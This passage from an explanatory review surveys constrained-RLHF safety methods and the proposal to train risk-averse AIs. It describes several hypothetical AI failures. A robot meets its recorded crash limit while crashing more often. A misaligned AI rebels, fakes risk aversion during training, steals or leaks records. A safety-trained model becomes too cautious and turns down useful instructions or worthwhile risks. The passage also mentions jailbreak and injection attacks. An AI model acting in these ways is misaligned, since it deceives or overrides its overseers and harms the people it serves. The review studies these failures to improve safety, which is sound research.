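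A method that reduces severe harm should produce less variation, but 83 prompts are too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs. A model that gave no harmful answers to 83 such prompts could still have a true failure rate of 3.5%.

### What "certifiable" covers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed penalty. Apart from the KL term, their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

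J_r(π) − λ max(0, J_c(π) − d)

where J_r is the average reward and J_c the average cost. An ordinary penalty charges for all cost, while this one charges only for average cost above the limit. With λ = 1,000, it would lead the delivery robot to take the short route on exactly 9.1% of trips, the mixture that no ordinary crash penalty could single out, because the charge depends on the policy's average over all trips.

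The theorem that gives CS-RLHF its name has a short proof. The best policy within the cost limit incurs no penalty. CS-RLHF's optimal policy must score at least as well after its penalty, so the penalty can't exceed its advantage in reward over that policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the advantage is at most R, and the average cost exceeds the limit by at most R/λ. With rewards from 0 to 10 and λ = 100, the excess is at most 0.1. Pandit and colleagues state the same bound for rewards between −R and R, but the advantage can then reach 2R, so λ would have to be twice as large to guarantee it.

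"Certifiable" therefore refers to a bound on the average cost-model score of a policy that solves the penalised problem exactly. Pandit and colleagues say the bound doesn't apply to each answer. Training a neural network doesn't find the exact solution, and they chose a moderate λ by trying several values, without using R, so the theorem explains why the method should work but doesn't certify the models they trained.

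The case for their new cost model is stronger. They argue that comparing answers is a poor way to learn whether one is safe, because training pushes one score above the other even when both answers are harmless. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, that model gave a cost of 0.80 to a harmless answer that recommended calling a locksmith, while the new model gave the same answer 0.05.

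Pandit and colleagues trained their harm model on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. It scores each answer between 0 and 1, so a harmless answer can't offset a harmful one with a negative score. By Markov's inequality, an average score of 0.05 means that at most 10% of answers can score 0.5 or more.

They then took 1,000 prompts, generated answers with both language models and had people check the answers that each cost model accepted:

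| Answers from | Cost model | Accepted as safe | Of these, safe according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF's | 786 | 714 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 217 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF's | 898 | 842 |

When either cost model accepted an answer as safe, people agreed more than 90% of the time. But the older cost model rejected hundreds of answers that people considered safe. Training with such a cost model encourages the language model to avoid harmless topics.

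These results are in tension with an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who used a plain safety classifier as the cost signal and found it much less effective at reducing harm than their combined cost model. The two classifiers were trained on different data, so neither experiment settles whether comparisons help.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, counting ties as half, CS-RLHF beat Safe RLHF 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. It beat SACPO 52% of the time on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. The gap with Safe RLHF was far larger on 120 *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. CS-RLHF gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF gave 98, but CS-RLHF's own cost model, which had also supplied its training signal, scored the answers in that test.

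### Applying the trade-off while text is generated

Retraining a large model each time a safety requirement changes is expensive. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model's weights alone and apply the trade-off when it generates text. Their method, LARA, scores each possible answer by

r(x, y) − λ C(x, y)

and uses a small set of prompts to find the right λ in advance. For a given λ, the best policy for the objective with the KL term has an exact formula:

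π_λ(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − λ C(x, y)) / β)

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a harmful answer, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, or a refusal, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With β = 1, the formula gives:

| λ | Chance of the harmful answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.8 |
| 1.02 | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7% | −1.0 |

Raising λ never increases the expected cost, so a simple search finds the λ at which the expected cost equals the limit. For the delivery robot, a λ of 910 only produced a tie between routes. Here the KL term prevents ties by giving each λ exactly one best policy, which can be a mixture. The table also shows that a limit of zero can be weak, since the model meets it while giving the harmful answer a quarter of the time.

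LARA works most directly with *Best-of-N*, which generates N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-N only approximates the formula. At λ = 1.02, the refusal has the higher score, so Best-of-N returns the harmful answer only when every sample is harmful. That happens 25% of the time with two samples but 0.1% with ten. LARA can also steer a model token by token, but Chittepu and colleagues describe that use as a heuristic that doesn't enforce the limit exactly.

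The estimate of λ provably approaches the right value as the calibration data grows, but the bound is very loose. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1 and β = 1, bringing one part of the error term below 0.1 takes about 240 million sampled answers per prompt. The experiments are better evidence that a small calibration set is enough. On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, Best-of-N exceeded the cost limit when λ was below the calibrated value, and was less helpful than it needed to be when λ was above it. The calibrated value also satisfied the limit on Llama-3.1-8B.

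Chittepu and colleagues trained their reward and cost models on *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and compared the methods on 1,024 of its test prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, when scored by Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models, LARA with Best-of-N was more helpful than SafeDPO, which does change the model's weights, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best. Under both kinds of evaluation, two of the three token-by-token methods were less helpful than the model they started from.

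A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated Best-of-N almost the same whether the safety penalty λ was zero, 0.6 (the calibrated value) or 2. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a single judgement of quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the published models. That is plausible, but the penalty may also have changed features that mainly affect the scores of cost models trained on similar data. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations.

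### Guarantees about scores on a set of prompts

HC-RLHF's guarantee, CS-RLHF's theorem and LARA's calibration all concern the average score from a learned cost model on a particular distribution of prompts, and people may disagree with the scores. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of test answers correctly. Of the 898 CS-RLHF answers that its own cost model classified as safe, people judged 56 (6.2%) unsafe.

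HC-RLHF and LARA train their cost models only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the boundary at zero in Safe RLHF, so a score of zero may not separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Comparisons depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score fits the data equally well. That change could push a language model over a cost limit of zero even though its answers are the same. A developer could set the boundary by checking a sample of scores against human safety labels.

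Evaluations often have the same weakness. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), for example, uses one published cost model both to train its language model and to evaluate it. If that cost model rates a type of harmful answer as safe, the evaluation will too.

The average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model's average cost is −3 on ordinary prompts and +5 on jailbreak prompts. If 1% of test prompts are jailbreaks, the overall average is −2.92, well below zero. If an attacker sends only jailbreaks, the average is +5. Chittepu and colleagues state that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and in use, and acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

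### Models that use tools, and larger models

The main experiments on all five methods evaluate written text. None measures the harm a model causes over a long task when it has tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn conversations as a limitation of Safe RLHF.

Tool use makes the cost harder to define. Reading a password file, opening a network connection and sending a message can each be harmless, but together they can leak the password. A cost model that scores one answer at a time could miss this, so it would need to score the whole sequence of actions. The CMDP framework allows costs over many steps, but most of these methods treat a single answer as the whole episode.

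RSA's test on R-Judge comes closest. R-Judge contains 569 records of multi-turn interactions in areas such as finance, programming and web use, and the model has to say which are unsafe. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct under *injection attacks*, which plant misleading instructions in the material a model reads:

| Method | Unsafe records it flagged | Safe records it accepted |
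|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 64% | 40% |
| SACPO | 83% | 23% |
| RSA with the exponential measure | 91% | 31% |
| RSA with CVaR | 81% | 49% |

A model that guessed at random would have two percentages that add up to about 100%. The untrained version and SACPO do only slightly better, at 104% and 106%, so SACPO mostly just flags more records, both safe and unsafe. RSA with CVaR is a real improvement at 130%, but it still flags half of the safe records. The test also measures whether a model recognises dangerous behaviour by others, which doesn't show that the model would avoid causing danger itself.

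All the models in these experiments are small. The text models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to prompts with images, tested models with 7 billion. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion, about 50 times as many as the largest tested here. Companies generally don't publish the sizes of the most capable commercial models.

Separate scores for helpfulness and safety have been used in larger models, including Llama 2, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2 as an example of combining several scores with weights that developers adjust by hand. Safe RLHF was designed to replace that practice, so Llama 2 provides no evidence about how a cost limit performs at that size. A larger model might recognise harmful requests more reliably, but it might also be better at finding harmful answers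 that its cost model scores as safe.

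## What happens when the measure of risk is wrong

Training can limit only the cost that the system measures, so a policy can stay within its limit and still do harm if the measurement is wrong. Critics therefore say that constraints may only move the *alignment problem*, the problem of getting an agent to act as its user intends, from the reward function to the cost function.

### The case for separate costs, and the evidence since

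Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach an agent costs in the same way they teach it rewards, and they conjecture that costs kept separate from rewards are easier to transfer to new tasks and easier to learn. A ban on hitting people still applies when an agent switches from assembling widgets to assembling doodads, though the reward for assembling widgets may be of little use. Separate costs may also be easier to learn because an algorithm that exploits a problem's structure has fewer possibilities to search and usually needs less data.

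Safety Gym doesn't test any of these claims, because its simulator supplies the cost. Later work supports the claim about teaching costs. Dai and colleagues' language model gave far fewer harmful answers after training with a cost model learned from human labels.

There is weaker evidence that separation makes learning easier. Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, but this doesn't show that a model needs less data. A direct test would train combined and separate models on the same number of labels and compare their errors.

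The language-model experiments also provide little evidence about transfer between tasks, because each cost model is used on the same task it was trained on, answering prompts. Even if a rule applies to a new task, the model that detects violations may fail there. "Don't hit people" applies equally on a pavement and in a warehouse, but a detector trained on upright pedestrians may miss a worker kneeling to open a box.

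### A robot that meets its limit and crashes more often

Suppose the delivery robot detects crashes with a front bumper, which doesn't register side crashes. Its owner limits the recorded crash risk of every trip to 0.1%. The robot has a third route, through a narrow passage where its side often clips people squeezing past. A side crash doesn't stop the robot, so it still delivers the parcel and earns the full reward.

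| Route | Steps | Recorded crash risk | Actual crash risk | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 1% | 1% | 89 |
| Passage | 12 | 0.05% | 2.05% | 87.95 |
| Long | 20 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 79.99 |

Without a limit, the robot would take the short route and crash on 1% of its trips. The limit rules out that route, so the robot takes the passage, which is eight steps faster than the long route. It then crashes on about 2% of its trips. The limit has doubled the crash rate, although the robot's records show that it is well within the limit.

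The limit removes fast routes where the bumper registers crashes, so maximising reward favours fast routes where crashes fall in the bumper's blind spot. This happens even if the robot has no information about the blind spot.

A stricter limit doesn't reliably help. A limit of 0.02% would select the long route here, but only because the passage also has some frontal crashes. If the passage's frontal crash risk were 0.005%, a limit of 0.008% would rule out the long route and still allow the passage.

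Further testing with the same bumper would miss the same kinds of crashes, so the owner needs an independent check. Someone who watched video of 200 randomly chosen trips through the passage would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one crash.

### Different faults need different repairs

A missing sensor is one of several reasons why a policy can meet its limit and still be dangerous.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
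|---|---|---|
| Omitted harm | The bumper doesn't register side crashes | Another sensor, or a separate cost |
| Erroneous cost model | A camera system mistakes a crouching child for a bin | Human labels from the situations the policy enters |
| Changed conditions | Ice makes a route dangerous that was safe in summer | New tests, a safety margin, or a rule against going out on ice |
| Limit set too high | A 0.1% limit per trip permits about ten crashes a day in a fleet that makes 10,000 trips | A lower limit |

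If risk is measured accurately but the limit on it is too high, better measurement can't fix the problem. People have to decide that a limit of, for example, ten crashes a day is too high.

Changed conditions are a particular problem for constrained policies because maximising reward tends to use up the whole risk allowance. For example, under a 0.1% limit on average crash risk, the robot's best policy mixes the short and long routes and has a risk of exactly 0.1%. If rain doubles the crash risk on every route, that policy's risk rises to 0.2%, twice the limit. A robot that always took the long route would still have a risk of only 0.02%.

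### Preparing for the worst plausible measure

If a designer doesn't know exactly how the cost measure is wrong, one response is to list the plausible versions and train the policy against the worst of them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

minimise over policies θ the maximum over ξ in Ξ of f_ξ(λ_θ)

Here λ_θ records how often the policy takes each action in each state, and f_ξ turns those frequencies into an overall cost that depends on the parameter ξ. Ξ is the set of values of ξ the designer considers possible, such as every value within a fixed distance of the best estimate. Training alternates between searching Ξ for the value that gives the current policy the highest cost and changing the policy to reduce its cost at that value.

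Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning is a special case in which ξ is the Lagrange multiplier. The worst-case choice is then a large multiplier whenever the policy exceeds its cost limit. Varying only the multiplier doesn't protect against errors in how the cost is measured, so Ξ must include different versions of the cost function to do that.

The owner of the delivery robot might suspect that the bumper misses some crashes without knowing how many. If it misses at most a share m of them, the actual risk is at most the recorded risk divided by 1 − m. The owner now requires this worst-case figure to be below 0.1%:

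| Largest share of crashes the bumper might miss | Passage, worst case | Long route, worst case | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.01% | passage |
| 75% | 0.2% | 0.04% | long route |
| 95% | 1% | 0.2% | stay parked |

An allowance of 75% leads to the right choice, even though the bumper misses about 98% of crashes in the passage. An allowance of 95% is more accurate for the passage, but it also rules out the long route, where the bumper misses no crashes. A better set Ξ would let the share of missed crashes vary by route, but the owner would need to know something about where side crashes happen to build it.

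Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to policies whose worst-case performance no small adjustment would noticeably improve. The proof takes the set of costs, Ξ, as given. If nobody has thought of side crashes, every cost in Ξ will omit them, and so will the worst case.

### Penalising disagreement among learned models

Developers can get some warning of errors in a learned cost model by training several copies and comparing their scores. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human preferences with the same settings, so the models differed only through chance in training. The ten scores for one answer about who created Superman still varied widely.

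The method limits how far training can move a language model from its starting policy, and the limit is stricter for changes that depend on uncertain scores. In the simplest version, a change in an answer's probability counts toward the limit as the square of the change multiplied by the variance of the answer's score. If one answer's scores have four times the variance of another's, the same change counts four times as much. The language model therefore learns mainly from answers on which the reward models agree.

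In a simulation with 1,000 possible answers, the variances of the scores ranged from 3 to 100. The new method and the ordinary one had almost the same average return, 4.644 and 4.643, but the standard deviation of the return was 0.04 with the new method and 0.13 with the ordinary one. When the variances were all between 70 and 100, the two methods performed similarly, because the scores were all about equally unreliable.

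The same idea can apply to costs. The designer adds k standard deviations to the average estimated cost, as in HC-RLHF, but measures the spread across cost models instead of across answers. Suppose ten cost models give the passage an average crash risk of 0.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.03%. The passage meets the 0.1% limit with k = 0, but with k = 1 the estimate rises to 0.11% and the robot has to go another way.

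Disagreement between models reveals only some kinds of error. Banerjee and Gopalan assume that each score is the true value plus random noise, with no consistent direction. But ten models trained on the bumper's records would all learn that side crashes are harmless, so they would agree. Checking for disagreement is better at detecting situations with little data than situations where the data are wrong.

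### Asking a person or stopping

A system can also hand over a decision to a person when its models' predictions differ too much. The delivery robot might stop at an unfamiliar junction and send video to a remote operator, who chooses the next move. This avoids acting on an uncertain estimate, but the designer has to decide how much uncertainty justifies an interruption.

Suppose one trip in 1,000 includes a dangerous situation, and the fleet makes 10,000 trips a day. The robots ask for help in 90% of the dangerous situations and on 2% of ordinary trips. Operators receive about 209 requests a day, nine of which involve danger. At five minutes each, the requests take about 17 hours of work, and the robots still miss one dangerous situation a day. If catching 99% of the dangerous situations meant asking for help on 20% of ordinary trips, the work would rise to about 167 hours a day. Operators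 who see so many false alarms may start approving requests without looking carefully.

This works only where stopping is safe and the robot detects its own uncertainty. In the passage, it wouldn't ask for help, because its cost models would make wrong predictions with high confidence.

### When caution leaves nothing to do

Combining these precautions can rule out every action. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left, turn right, go straight or stop, and all four actions are safe. Each plausible cost model has a 5% chance of wrongly rating any given action as too dangerous, and the errors are independent. The robot may take an action only if every model rates it safe enough.

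| Number of models | Chance that all approve a given safe action | Chance that the robot has no permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 60% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 73% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 98% |

Real models share some of their errors, so the problem would grow more slowly than this. But if every model must approve an action, adding a model can only remove permitted actions. If no action passes, the robot still has to do something, even if that is standing still, so the designer needs a further rule, such as taking the action with the lowest estimated risk.

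Safety training can also make language models more cautious in decisions unrelated to safety. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its willingness to take risks. The caution persisted under prompts designed to change it, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that it can discourage worthwhile risks. For example, an adviser that always recommends a savings account may cost a young investor a lot of money, even if a cost model would flag none of its answers.

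### Training AI systems to avoid gambles for resources

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a safeguard that doesn't require an accurate measure of harm. Developers would train AI systems to be *risk-averse in resources* such as money and computing power, so that each additional dollar is worth less to the system than the one before. If such a system were *misaligned*, with goals its developers didn't intend, it would prefer a modest payment it was likely to receive to a rebellion that could gain it more but was less likely to succeed. Developers could therefore pay it to cooperate.

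Their example AI values a wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Under this formula, $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and no amount is worth more than 1. The AI would take a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, because it values that gamble at about $38.

Suppose the AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning vast resources and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Rebellion is then worth at most 0.5. If it cooperates, it expects to receive a payment of x dollars with probability p, which is worth p × u(x). It prefers to cooperate when

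x > −100 ln(1 − 0.5/p)

| AI's estimate of the chance that people will pay (p) | Smallest sufficient offer, in whole dollars |
|---|---|
| 90% | $82 |
| 51% | $394 |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% or less | none |

A risk-neutral AI would want more than half the universe's resources, even if it were certain of being paid. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 would need an offer worth only $394 today, or about 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year. The exact degree of risk aversion matters little. With a coefficient of 0.000001, the AI would need about $3.94 million, which Thornley and MacAskill argue could still be affordable for a very capable system.

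The proposal makes the AI averse to risk in its own gains but places no limit on harm to others. Its formula is a version of the exponential utility that older work applied to an agent's return. Risk aversion can deter rebellion because a rebellion might fail, and the AI would then lose what it would otherwise have earned. But if someone offers the AI a guaranteed $500 to leak medical records, its wealth is not at risk, so risk aversion gives it no reason to refuse. Only its other goals or the threat of losing future payments could give it one.

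Too much risk aversion can encourage petty crime. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 it cooperates, but above about 0.07 it tries to steal.

### Objections to the proposal

The main limitation, shown in the last row of the table, is that no offer can dissuade an AI that considers a successful rebellion more likely than payment. Thornley and MacAskill accept this for extremely powerful systems, but they expect earlier ones to be less confident. Developers could pay those earlier systems to reveal their goals and help with safety research. The systems would have to trust the offers, which is difficult because developers control almost everything an AI sees and may make fake offers in tests. Risk aversion could also lead an AI to wait until it was nearly sure of success, so people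 would get fewer warnings from failed rebellions. Paid confessions could replace some of those warnings, but they might persuade fewer people.

The AI could also be too cautious. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, it would turn down a nearly certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. An AI that cared only about human welfare and was equally averse to losses of welfare might disobey useful instructions that slightly raised the risk of disaster. Thornley and MacAskill say it might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and prefer to pair it with following instructions within fixed rules.

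The proposal also depends on risk aversion learned from small gambles carrying over to the much larger stakes of a rebellion. An AI that already had ambitious goals might fake risk aversion during training. Thornley and MacAskill hope to prevent this by teaching risk aversion early, since it is a simple preference that a model might learn before it can deceive in this way.

Experiments so far have had partial success. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on low-stakes choices and tested it on choices with astronomically high stakes. Before training, it chose the safe, cooperative option 2% of the time. That rose to about 70% after training on example answers, 52% after direct preference optimization and 39% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity as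 it ran. They conclude that the model does not yet cooperate consistently enough for a reliable failsafe. If each choice were independent, a model that cooperated 70% of the time would have a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a general disposition instead. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to behave as if such a description were always in their instructions. On tests that changed the format of the choices, the best Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format by other methods. On the Gemma models, the other methods did as well or better.

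The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, and turned down favourable gambles on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards over later ones. This could weaken the proposal, because Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment for safety research until people can judge its quality. At a 10% annual discount rate, a five-year delay raises the necessary offer from $394 to about $633, and the offer would have to be larger still for a less patient AI.
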